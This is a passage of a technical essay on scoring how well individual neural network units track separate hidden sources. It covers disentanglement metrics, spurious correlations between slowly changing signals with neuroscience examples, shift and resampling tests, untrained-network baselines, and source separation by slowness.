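| Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three noisy units | 0.77 | 0.90 | at most 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Rotated by 20° | 0.77 | 0.94 | at most 0.36 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 45 degrees, the units have no selectivity, and every selectivity score except MCC is 0. MCC is still 0.71 because it averages only the correlations in the matched cells and leaves out the equally high ones next to them. This floor falls as the number of sources grows, and is only 0.125 for the 64-unit code in the first section. An MCC of 0.7 can therefore mean complete blending in a two-unit network but substantial alignment in a large one.

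The two middle codes have the same r² difference, but MCC ranks the rotated code higher and disentanglement ranks the noisy units higher. Disentanglement is very sensitive to small stray weights. At 20 degrees of rotation, the smaller weight is about a third of the larger one, but the score is already down to 0.16. Decoding shows the real difference, which is that noise loses information and rotation doesn't.

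Eastwood and Williams caution that if the data determine sources like these Gaussian ones only up to a rotation, disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, while informativeness remains valid.

The scores disagree in similar ways on trained networks. Carbonneau and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked the trained models with each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were partly reversed. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), one model has the highest Eastwood–Williams score on images of 3D shapes, at 0.867, while another has the highest MIG and SAP, at only 0.169 and 0.224. MIG and SAP both subtract the runner-up in each column from the largest entry, so their agreement is unsurprising.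 One response is to report several scores side by side, as *GDLAM* (2026) does with modularity, MIG and the Eastwood–Williams scores.

### What correlation misses

Angles are a common case in which Pearson correlation fails. If an angle is uniformly distributed from 0 to 360 degrees and two units carry its sine and cosine, the units together determine the angle, but the sine's correlation with it is −0.78 and the cosine's is 0. Ridgeway and Mozer use this kind of code to argue against requiring compactness, because two units represent the closeness of 359 and 1 degrees better than one unit can.

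Spearman's rank correlation is enough for a relationship that bends but never changes direction. It replaces every value with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It doesn't help with a relationship that rises and then falls. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses Spearman's correlation for MCC.

*Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) handles more general shapes by fitting a small neural network to each matched pair on half of the data and computing the correlation on the other half, but it first chooses the pairs using ordinary correlations. This would fail in an example that *ICE-BeeM* uses to illustrate matching, where two units carry the squares of two sources in swapped order. If the sources are symmetric around 0, every correlation between a unit and a source is 0, so the correlations can't identify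 the right pairs. Mutual information would identify them, so it is better for matching when units might respond in this way.

A delay between source and unit lowers their correlation more when the source is fast. Suppose a unit copies its source perfectly but one frame late. Its correlation with the source equals the source's autocorrelation at one frame, which in the first section was 0.8 for the face outline and 0 for the mouth. A network that copied both sources one frame late would therefore seem to track only the face outline. Computing the correlation at several delays solves this, but the range must be fixed in advance and be the same for every pair of unit and source, because taking the highest correlation over many delays inflates the score.

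Some units respond to combinations of sources. Let s1 and s2 again be coin flips, and let a unit be active only when both are 1. Its r² with each source is 1/3, so it looks like a noisy blend of the two. The remaining third of its variance comes from their interaction, which a regression can detect if it includes the product s1s2 as a predictor. A unit equal to that product is harder to detect because it has no correlation or mutual information with either source alone. It depends only on the two together, so a table that scores each unit against each source separately cannot show the relationship.

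### When the sources are correlated

Suppose the mouth and outline have a correlation of 0.8. A unit that follows the mouth perfectly then has an r² of 1 with the mouth and 0.64 with the outline, so its r² difference is only 0.36, even though no unit could be more selective.

MCC errs in the opposite direction. Let one unit be s1 + εs2 and the other εs1 + s2, where ε is between 0 and 1, and let the sources have correlation ρ. Joshi and colleagues derive the correlation of each unit with its main source:

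$$r = \frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 when the sources are independent and 0.98 when their correlation ρ is 0.8, while the r² difference drops from 0.60 to 0.13. The units compute the same blend in both cases, so neither change reflects a change in the network. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 as ρ does, however blended the units remain.

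Partial correlation removes this effect by correlating a unit with one source after subtracting what the other sources predict linearly. For two sources it is

$$r_{h1\cdot 2} = \frac{r_{h1}-r_{h2}\,\rho}{\sqrt{(1-r_{h2}^2)(1-\rho^2)}}$$

where r_h1 and r_h2 are the unit's ordinary correlations with the two sources. If a unit follows the mouth with some noise, its correlations might be 0.9 with the mouth and 0.72 with the outline. The partial correlations are then 0.78 and 0, which correctly show that the unit responds only to the mouth.

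Alternatively, one can predict the unit's activity from all the sources in a single regression. For the unit s1 + 0.5s2, the weights are 1 and 0.5 whatever the correlation between the sources. Regression is therefore better for describing how a unit blends sources, but its estimates become less precise as the sources become more correlated. With two sources, the variance of the weights grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 10 for 0.95.

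*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) builds a score, T-MEX, on the same idea. For each pair of unit and source, it tests whether the two are still related once the other sources are known, then counts the pairs where the result differs from the expected pattern. If three units should each follow a different one of three sources, six of the nine pairs should show no relationship. At a significance level of 0.05, these six produce 0.3 errors on average even for a perfect code. Because each test gives only a yes or no, a trace of blending counts as much as an even mixture when the dataset is large enough. T-MEX is therefore useful for checking whether a pattern holds exactly, but regression weights are better for measuring how far a network is from it.

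Such corrections fail when some sources determine another. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with a temperature, resistance, current and voltage. The temperature fixes the resistance, and the current and resistance fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. Once the others are known, the voltage has no variation left to correlate with anything. Whether a unit follows the voltage or the product of current and resistance then depends on which description one prefers.

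### When units outnumber sources

A layer with hundreds of units will often contain several that follow the same source. When Carbonneau and colleagues gave each source two identical units, both MIG and SAP fell to 0, while the disentanglement score computed with random forests stayed at 1. Duplicates don't matter if the question is whether single units specialise, so it is more informative to compare each unit's scores across sources, along the rows.

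MCC matches units to sources one-to-one and leaves out the extra units, so a high MCC doesn't show whether those units are selective. MCC can also be too low. When Joshi and colleagues spread each source over its own group of units, so that no single unit was sufficient, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per source to about 0.65 with ten, even though all the sources were still recoverable. Disentanglement can be too high. For units that each blended all the sources, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per source to about 0.80 with ten.

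When there are fewer units than sources, MCC can leave whole sources out of the score. Joshi and colleagues kept a single unit that followed one of ten sources perfectly and got an MCC of 1, because their version averaged only over the matched pairs. Counting each unmatched source as 0 would have given 0.1.

More units also give matching more chances to find an accidental correlation. For pure noise, Joshi and colleagues estimate that with m units and n independent samples, MCC is at least roughly

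$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For 10 units and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48, and in simulations with half as many units as samples they observed about 0.83. They advise against relying on MCC when there are more than a tenth as many units as samples. But the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of units, so this ratio is a poor guide for large layers. With 4,096 units and 400 samples, the ratio is about 20 times higher than with 10 units and 20 samples, yet the formula gives only 0.20. They also recommend scoring random units with the same numbers of units, sources and samples, which is safer. For slow signals, the random units must vary equally slowly, because consecutive steps are not independent samples.

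### Which scores to report together

For a small network with independent sources and as many units as sources, the matched table of r² is the most useful result. It is small enough to print, and it shows both blended units and crowded sources. It can be summarised by the gap between the matched cell and the largest other cell in each row and each column. Unlike MCC, these gaps fall to 0 for a fully blended code. They also don't depend on a number of bins, as MIG does, or a type of regression, as disentanglement does. MCC is still worth reporting because many published results use it.

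The gaps should be reported together with how well a linear decoder recovers each source from the layer. If the gaps are small and decoding is good, the layer represents the sources but mixes them across units. If the gaps are small and decoding is poor, the layer has either lost the sources or encodes them nonlinearly, and mutual information or a nonlinear decoder can help tell which.

If the sources are correlated, the table should show squared partial correlations instead of r², along with the regression weights. In a large layer, the row gaps for all units matter more than the matched pairs, because duplicate units are likely and matching ignores most of the units.

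All of these scores need two baselines, one from random units and one from the same network before training. Researchers should also report the scores of individual runs, because an average does not show how much the runs differ.

For networks with fast and slow units, the position-based score should be reported alongside the matched score. If the matched score is high and the position-based score is low, each source has its own unit, but a unit's memory does not determine which source it tracks.

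## When is a high correlation an artefact?

A unit and an unrelated source can correlate strongly if both change slowly. A leaky unit can also follow a slow source better than a fast one before it has learned anything. Both effects make it look as if slow units specialise in slow sources, but they need different remedies. The first will show up as a coincidence in fresh data. The second will persist however much data is used, because it is a real relationship, though it comes from the unit's memory rather than from learning.

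### Why slow signals correlate by chance

Suppose a researcher records a unit and an unrelated source for 1,000 steps. If the steps were independent samples, the correlation r would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. But if the unit and the source both change slowly and are both high at one step, they will probably both stay high for many steps, and those steps together are little more evidence of a relationship than one step would be.

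To see how much this matters, scale both signals to mean 0 and variance 1, so that r is roughly the average of the products h(n)s(n). The variance of this average is a sum over all pairs of steps. Because the signals are unrelated, each pair contributes the unit's autocorrelation times the source's autocorrelation at the delay between the two steps. For a long recording this gives

$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_h(k)\,\rho_s(k)\right)$$

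If the autocorrelations decay geometrically, as aᵏ for the unit and bᵏ for the source, the sum is ab/(1 − ab), and

$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this result to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. One can read the result as replacing N with a smaller effective sample size, N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab). With N = 1,000 and a = b = 0.95, the effective sample size is about 51 and the standard deviation of r is 0.14.

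The usual significance test assumes 1,000 independent samples, so any correlation beyond ±0.062 counts as significant at the 5% level. But the chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.14, so about 66% of unrelated pairs pass. A longer recording doesn't fix this, because the cut-off shrinks as fast as the chance correlations do. With 100,000 steps, both are ten times smaller, and about 66% of unrelated pairs still pass.

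The formula depends on the product of the two autocorrelations, so the ordinary test is fine if either signal has none. Chance correlations are therefore largest between slow units and slow sources. For example, suppose a unit is unrelated to both the mouth and the face outline of the first section, and its activity has the autocorrelation of a leaky unit with α = 0.6 driven by noise. The variance of r is 1/N for the mouth and 2.6/N for the outline, so the average chance r² is 2.6 times higher for the outline. A layer of such units would have a higher average r² with the slow source even if none of them had any connection with it.

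Afyouni and colleagues show in brain scans that autocorrelation can make unrelated signals look correlated. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's, both at rest. About 6 regions should have passed a 5% test by chance, but 40 did. After a correction for autocorrelation, only 3 did.

### Picking the best of many units

Researchers usually look through a layer and report the units that fit best, rather than testing one unit chosen in advance. Among 500 units that are unrelated to the source and vary independently of each other, the largest |r| is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. With about 1,000 independent samples, that is an |r| of 0.10, but with an effective sample size of 51 it is about 0.45, or 20% of the variance. The maximum is smaller in a layer where many units vary together, because there are fewer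 independent chances of a high correlation.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.0001. If the test still assumes 1,000 independent samples, this raises the correlation cut-off to just 0.12, and 38% of the unrelated units pass. When the standard deviation accounts for autocorrelation, the cut-off is a little over 0.5. Correcting for the number of units is therefore not enough unless the test also corrects for autocorrelation. The noise floor that Joshi and colleagues give for one-to-one matching, √(2 ln m / n), needs the same correction. For 500 units, it is 0.11 if n is 1,000 and 0.49 if n is corrected to 51.

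### Neurons that seemed to encode value

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem for years, because they also look for single neurons that track slowly changing hidden variables. One such variable is an action value, the reward an animal expects from an action. In the usual model, it is a weighted average of past rewards, so it changes slowly from trial to trial. Many studies have reported that 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure, represent action values.

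Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran the standard analysis on simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount on each trial. These neurons were unrelated to the task, but the analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with the slightly less than 10% expected by chance. It also classified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode action values, missing the rest because their firing was noisy. The proportion of neurons classified as action-value neurons therefore could not distinguish the two populations.

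Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings with action values from unrelated simulated sessions, and the analysis wrongly classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, as representing action values. Doubling the number of blocks in the task did not lower the error rate. For random walks, more trials should raise it, because the significance cut-off falls while the chance correlations stay the same size.

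To correct for this, they tested whether each neuron correlates more strongly with the action values of its own session than with those of other sessions. On simulated data, the test reduced the share of random-walk neurons misidentified as action-value neurons to the chance level of about 10%, but it also reduced the share of true action-value neurons detected from 42% to 29%. When they applied it to earlier basal ganglia recordings, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

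Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from eight brain areas in rats. They simulated unrelated neurons with about as much autocorrelation as the real ones. The ordinary test classified a little over 10% of these as action-value neurons where 5% was expected, a much smaller excess than with random walks. They also applied four stricter tests, each of which misclassified about 5% of the simulated neurons. Three of these tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, the comparison with other sessions, found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

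Shin and colleagues also found that comparing sessions might be too strict a test. In their task, the better option always changed sides at the start of a new block, and blocks were about equally long. The action values of two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposition, so a neuron that really followed its own session's values would also correlate with the values from other sessions.

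I find the reanalysis convincing on the main point that autocorrelation can't explain all the value signals in those recordings.

Two of the four tests deserve less weight, though, because they scramble the timing of a neuron's slow and fast fluctuations. This method gives many false positives when neurons drift over a whole session. The two sides also analysed different recordings, so each could be right about its own data. Both sides agree that the ordinary test overcounts.

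Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second objection, unrelated to timescale. Neurons that encode the probability of choosing an action rather than its value also correlate with action values, and the standard analysis misclassified 38% of them. This is the problem of correlated sources from the previous section, which tests for chance correlation cannot solve.

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) illustrates the statistical problem with an implausible correlation. Meijer correlated the firing rates of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of each recording. About 70% of the neurons had a significant correlation, compared with 4.9% when random numbers replaced the prices. After a Bonferroni correction, about 35% of the neurons' correlations with price remained significant.

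Meijer also tried three ways of building a null distribution. Shuffling the time points left 41.5% of neurons significantly correlated with price, because shuffling destroys the slow variation that causes the false correlations. Using prices from other dates, which vary just as slowly, reduced this to 5.6%, and sliding the price series along the recording reduced it to 4.2%.

### Shifting the source in time

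A null distribution for slow signals has to keep their slowness and break only the link between them. The simplest way is a circular shift. One cuts the record of the source at some point, moves the first piece to the end, and correlates the result with the unit's unchanged activity. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* uses every possible shift of a record with L steps:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{s : |r_s| \ge |r_0|\}}{L}$$

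where r₀ is the original correlation and r_s the correlation after a shift of s steps, with s from 1 to L − 1. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) stresses that listing all the shifts doesn't make the test valid. Under the null hypothesis, every circular shift of the data must be as probable as the original.

This condition is usually not met exactly, because the end of a record does not join smoothly onto its beginning. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* describes its circular-shift test as approximate for this reason. The test also leaves out shifts of less than a minute, which would hardly change the alignment of the overlapping 30-second windows.

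The effect of the join depends on the length of the record. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris simulated neurons that changed level only about twice in a session, and found that circular shifts gave far too many false positives. In *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) proved that a slightly stricter version of the test keeps errors near the intended rate if both series are stationary (their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time), each soon becomes nearly independent of its own past, and replacing a short stretch of data hardly changes the score. The two results are consistent if the record must be much longer than its slowest timescale. A record of 1,000 samples may be too short for a source like the one in *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* (Hummos, Wang and colleagues, 2026),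 which changed only every 160 samples, because the record would contain about six of its values.

Circular shifts also fail for strictly periodic sources. If the slow state in Rahimi Moghaddam et al. alternates between two values every five steps, a shift of five steps flips its sign and a shift of ten restores it. One shift in five then gives the original |r|, so p cannot fall below 0.2, even for a unit that copies the state perfectly. For the fast state, every shift gives the same |r|, so p is always 1. The test is informative only if the sources switch at random times.

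A linear shift avoids the join. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, arrived at the same version independently:

1. Cut r steps from each end of the unit's record. (Here r is a number of steps, not a correlation.)
2. Correlate what remains with equally long stretches of the source, shifted by −r to r steps.
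3. Count the shifts, including the zero shift, whose correlation is at least as strong as the unshifted one. Call this number B.
4. Reject independence at the 5% level if B/(r + 1) is at most 0.05.

The divisor is r + 1 rather than 2r + 1, the number of shifts, because neighbouring shifts give similar correlations and so are not separate draws. The case B = 1 shows why r + 1 is safe. A shift is a peak if its correlation is stronger than that of every other shift within r steps. Two peaks can't be within r steps of each other, so any r + 1 consecutive shifts contain at most one. If the source is stationary and unrelated to the unit, every shift is equally likely to be a peak, so the probability that the zero shift is a peak is at most 1/(r + 1), which is 0.05 when r = 19.

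The test requires only that the series being shifted is stationary. In Yuan and Shou's simulations, it stayed within the 5% error rate for all eight stationary systems, while each competing test exceeded that rate for at least one. However, it is less sensitive, especially when the unit lags behind its source. Suppose a leaky unit with α = 0.6 receives only a slow source whose autocorrelation is 0.8ᵏ at a delay of k steps. The unit's correlation is 0.91 with the current value of the source and 0.93 with the previous one. Because the unshifted correlation isn't the highest, the test with r = 19 will usually miss this unit, even though it tracks its source very well. Yuan and Shou recommend building in a delay chosen before looking at the data, or testing several delays with a Bonferroni correction.

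### Drawing the sources again

Researchers who study artificial networks usually have a better option, because they generate the data themselves. Harris calls it the pseudosession method and found it the most reliable of those he compared. For a network it works like this:

1. Run the network on a source sequence and record the units.
2. Draw 999 new source sequences from the same random generator, without running the network on them.
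3. Score the recorded activity against each new sequence.
4. Add 1 to the number of new sequences that score at least as high as the real one, and divide by 1,000.

If four of the new sequences correlate with the hidden unit at least as strongly as the real one, p is 0.005. The new sequences change exactly as slowly as the original, so the null distribution has the right spread. Neither signal has to be stationary, and there is no need to estimate an autocorrelation. The method assumes only that the generator is known and involves chance. If a source always switches every five steps, only its starting point can be redrawn.

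The test works with any score, including one found by a search. To test the best of 500 units, one searches all 500 again for each new sequence and compares the highest scores with the original. For one-to-one matching, one repeats the matching for each new sequence. The null distribution then includes the increase in score that comes from selection, so no separate correction for the number of units is necessary.

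If there are several independent sources, the experimenter can redraw the slow source and keep the others fixed. If the sources are correlated, the new slow sequence has to be drawn from its distribution given the actual fast sequence. Otherwise, a unit that follows only the fast source will seem to follow the slow one as well. Harris points out that neuroscientists often can't do this because they don't know how their variables depend on each other. With synthetic data, the experimenter can do it, because they wrote the rule that relates the sources.

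A small p-value shows only that the unit's activity depends on the source in some way. In a network where every unit receives every input, this is true of almost all units, so almost all will reach significance if the run is long enough. The null distribution is therefore more useful as a noise floor for the scores than as a test of selectivity.

### Held-out runs and training seeds

Another way to deal with the search for the best unit is to choose it on one run and score it on another. An unrelated unit that reached 0.45 on the first run will average 0 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in the example above. But the second run has to be a new one. Splitting a single slow recording into training and test parts does not work, as Harris found when he predicted two kinds of slow behavioural variable from unrelated simulated neurons. One variable switched between blocks and the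 other changed continuously. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method found a relationship that did not exist:

| Method | Block variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 100% | 100% |
| Test on randomly chosen time points | 100% | 100% |
| Test on unbroken stretches of time | 54% | 92% |
| Train on the past, test on the future | 1% | 61% |
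| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Randomly chosen test points do so badly because each has neighbours in the training data with almost the same values. Even separate stretches of data share the slow drifts that run through the whole session. In one example of such a drift, from The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, an electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials. Those trials happen to be a block in which the stimulus usually appears on the left, so the neuron seems to signal the block.

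A proper held-out run of a network uses a newly drawn source sequence and either starts with the network's memory cleared or discards the first steps. A leaky unit with α = 0.6 retains only 0.6% of its old activity after ten steps, so few steps need to be discarded. The run must also be long, because its correlations are subject to the same chance variation.

Training several networks from different random seeds shows whether a result comes from the training method or is specific to one network. The 500 units of one network share their inputs and training history, so they are not 500 independent replications. If three units are interchangeable and each ends up tracking a different source, they will track the fast, medium and slow sources in that order in one network out of six on average. The probability that this happens in five or more of ten networks is only 1.5%. This calculation assumes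 that the networks are independent. If all ten are tested on the same short sequence, an accidental correlation between two slow sources in that sequence will affect every score in the same direction, so each network should have its own test sequence.

### Selectivity before learning

A result can survive all these tests and still have nothing to do with learning. Take a linear leaky unit with α = 0.6 that has never been trained. It receives a fast source f and a slow source s, independent of each other and both with variance 1, and gives them equal weights:

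$$h(n) = \alpha\,h(n-1) + (1-\alpha)\,[f(n)+s(n)]$$

The fast source has no autocorrelation, and the slow one has autocorrelation ρᵏ at a delay of k steps, with ρ = 0.8. The activity is a weighted sum of all past inputs, where the input from k steps ago has weight (1 − α)αᵏ.

Only the current value of f is related to f(n), so the covariance of the unit with the fast source is 1 − α = 0.4. Past values of s also resemble s(n), and they add to the covariance with the slow source:

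$$\text{Cov}(h,s) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{k\ge0}(\alpha\rho)^k = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha\rho} = \frac{0.4}{0.52} = 0.77$$

The variance of the activity has a part from each source:

$$\text{Var}(h) = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\left(1+\frac{1+\alpha\rho}{1-\alpha\rho}\right) = 0.25\,(1+2.85) = 0.96$$

Since both sources have variance 1, r² is the squared covariance divided by the variance of h. This gives 0.4²/0.96 = 0.17 for the fast source and 0.77²/0.96 = 0.62 for the slow one. The remaining 0.22 of the variance comes from old input that the current values don't predict. The values are similar for the mouth (0.18) and the face outline (0.58), whose autocorrelation falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over five frames.

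Other memory coefficients give the following values:

| α | r² with fast source | r² with slow source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

More memory always suppresses the fast source further, but at α = 0.9 the unit lags behind the slow source enough to track it less well.

A network with one memoryless unit and one unit with α = 0.6 would therefore have an average r² difference of 0.22 and an MCC of 0.75 without any training. Even with unequal weights, the unit with α = 0.6 correlates more strongly with the slow source unless its weight on the fast source is at least 1/(1 − αρ) = 1.92 times its weight on the slow source. If both weights are drawn at random from the same zero-mean Gaussian, about 69% of such untrained units correlate more strongly with the slow source.

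None of the earlier tests would detect a problem. The correlation of 0.78 with the slow source is real, so it far exceeds what freshly drawn sequences produce, recurs in every held-out run, and appears with most random seeds. But those tests use the null hypothesis that the unit and source are unrelated. A claim about learning should instead rest on a comparison with an untrained network that has the same memory.

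The obvious baseline is the same network before training, with its original weights, memory coefficients and resets, scored on the same test sequences. Subtracting its score from the trained network's score, separately for each seed, shows how much training added. For the three alternating states of Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues, an untrained linear unit with α = 0.6, equal weights and no reset would have a timescale-selectivity of about 0.23, ignoring noise and the slight correlations between the states. The memoryless unit would score 0 and the unit with α = 0.3 would score 0.03, so the average over all three units would be only about 0.09. Memory alone would therefore not give the whole network a high score. The baseline for their successful networks would have to include the resets, which may have tied units to sources from the start.

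Training also changes how large and how unequal the weights are, so the untrained network isn't a perfect match. A second baseline shuffles each unit's trained weights among its inputs without changing its memory. If a unit with α = 0.6 still correlates more strongly with the slow source after most shuffles, the difference comes from its memory and not from which inputs it learned to use. With six inputs, a few shuffles will preserve the learned pattern by chance. For example, a unit with large weights on just the two slow inputs keeps both there in one shuffle out of 15. It is therefore better to compare the trained score with the distribution of shuffled scores than with the score from a single shuffle.

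A different shuffle swaps whole sets of input weights between units but leaves each unit's memory coefficient in place. This keeps everything the network learned about separating the sources, but breaks any match between what a unit responds to and how long it retains its input. If the position-based score hardly drops, training contributed little to the match between memory and source.

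## Why would training line up single units with single sources?

Differences in how fast sources change can be enough to recover them from a mixture without labels. But a network trained only to reproduce its input need not use these differences, because it can reproduce the input just as well when each unit mixes several sources as when each unit tracks one. Some other factor has to favor units that track one source. The main candidates are unequal memory across units, and non-negative activity combined with a penalty on activity and weights.

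### Separating a linear mixture by speed

Take two independent sources with variance 1 whose autocorrelations at a delay of one step are 0.9 and 0.2. Two recordings each contain an unknown weighted sum of them. One can recover the sources in two stages:

1. Whiten the recordings, which means recombining them until each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. This undoes all of the mixing except for a rotation (and possibly a reflection).
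2. Compute the covariances between the whitened recordings and their values one step earlier, and find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning.

If the remaining rotation is Q, the lagged covariance matrix is QΛQᵀ, where Λ has the two autocorrelations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the 45-degree blend of the first section, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.35\\ 0.35 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

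The diagonal entries are the average of 0.9 and 0.2, and the off-diagonal entries are half their difference. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives 0.9 × (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.2 × (1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore the two autocorrelations, and the eigenvectors give the weights that undo the blend. The sum of the whitened recordings is proportional to the slow source, and their difference is proportional to the fast one.

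If both sources have an autocorrelation of 0.5, the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere under any rotation. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so the method cannot distinguish the aligned code from a blended one. Nearly equal autocorrelations make the method sensitive to estimation error. An error of 0.03 in the off-diagonal entries of Λ tilts the recovered axes by 2.5 degrees when the autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.2, but by 25 degrees when they are 0.55 and 0.50. According to *Blind Source Separation* (2016), separating sources with similar spectra is possible in theory but unreliable in practice.

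This method is AMUSE (Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction). Its main drawback, according to *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (2014), is that the sources' autocorrelations must differ at the one delay the researcher chose. For example, a source that takes a new random value every two frames has an autocorrelation of 0.5 at one frame and 0 at two. Another source might have 0.5 at one frame and 0.25 at two. AMUSE can't separate this pair at a delay of one frame, but it can at a delay of two. SOBI (Second Order Blind Identification) uses several delays and looks for a single rotation that makes the lagged covariance matrices at all of them as close to diagonal as possible. It still can't separate sources whose autocorrelations match at every delay it uses (*Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation*, 2018).

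Neither method needs non-Gaussian sources, because autocorrelations can determine even Gaussian ones up to order and scale, as *Independent Component Discovery in Temporal Count Data* (2026) points out.

### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced a method that looks for slowness directly. It seeks functions of the input whose outputs y₁, y₂, … change as little as possible over time. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) gives the objective and constraints as

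$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot y_i^2\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle y_i\rangle = 0,\quad \langle y_i^2\rangle = 1,\quad \langle y_i y_j\rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } i<j$$

where the angle brackets are averages over time and the dot is the rate of change. A constant output would be perfectly slow, but the variance constraint excludes it. The last constraint keeps the later outputs from copying the first.

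In discrete time, the average squared change of an output with variance 1 is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is its autocorrelation at one step. Minimising the change therefore maximises ρ, and with linear functions the method is the same as AMUSE at a delay of one step. In the example, the average squared change is 0.2 for the slow source, 1.6 for the fast source, and 0.9 for both units of the 45-degree blend.

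The total is 1.8 in both codes and stays the same under every rotation, so a penalty on the squared changes of all units equally would not favour alignment. Slow feature analysis separates the sources because it ranks its outputs, finding the slowest first and then, at each step, the slowest one uncorrelated with those already found.

To handle nonlinear mixing, Wiskott and Sejnowski first expand the input into many nonlinear functions, such as squares and products, and then solve the linear problem on those. This guarantees the best solution within the chosen family of functions. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) explains that if the family is rich enough and the sources are independent, the outputs don't depend on how the sources were mixed, and each output is a product of functions of the individual sources. These functions include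 "harmonics", which vary faster further up the series.

The harmonics of a slow source can be slower than another source, so the second-slowest output is not necessarily the second source. Suppose the source with autocorrelation 0.9 is Gaussian, and each value depends on the past only through the value before it. Its square, after subtracting the mean, has an autocorrelation of 0.81, and the source's higher harmonics have 0.9³, 0.9⁴ and so on. With squares and products in the expansion, the fast source is the third-slowest output, after the slow source and its square. With unlimited functions, it is the sixteenth.

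xSFA, an extension of slow feature analysis, separates sources by finding one, removing functions of it from the signal, and repeating. *Singular Sturm-Liouville Problems with Zero Potential (q=0) and Singular Slow Feature Analysis* (2020) attributes the method to a 2014 paper by Sprekeler and colleagues. When the sources' timescales are not clearly different, slow feature analysis may recover only a linear mixture of the sources. *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis* suggests applying independent component analysis to that mixture, provided the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

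### What changes when the mixing is nonlinear

For independent samples, knowing that the sources are non-Gaussian is enough to recover them from a linear mixture, but not from a general nonlinear one. Locatello and colleagues proved a version of the nonlinear result for representation learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They showed that no method using only the data can guarantee finding independent sources with a continuous distribution.

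One can build an alternative set of sources from two independent sources that are uniform between 0 and 1 by converting each to a standard Gaussian, rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and converting each result back to a uniform variable. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both originals. A generator that first undoes these steps and then applies the original mixing produces the same distribution of data. Units that each track one source in one set therefore mix the sources in the other, and more data can't show which set is true. Requiring the mixing to be linear rules out this alternative, because the conversions are nonlinear.

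The theorem does not settle what happens on real data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for any structure in the real generating process, and that some models may naturally converge on the true sources. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* states that the proof covers only independent sources, though a similar result probably holds for dependent ones.

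The order of the samples can rule out the rotated pair as independent sources. If the two Gaussian versions in the construction have one-step autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.2, the rotated variables are uncorrelated at any one moment, but each has a covariance of 0.35 with the other's previous value. That covariance would be 0 for independent sources. *Time Series Source Separation with Slow Flows* (2020) credits Sprekeler and colleagues with using differences in autocorrelation to make nonlinear separation possible.

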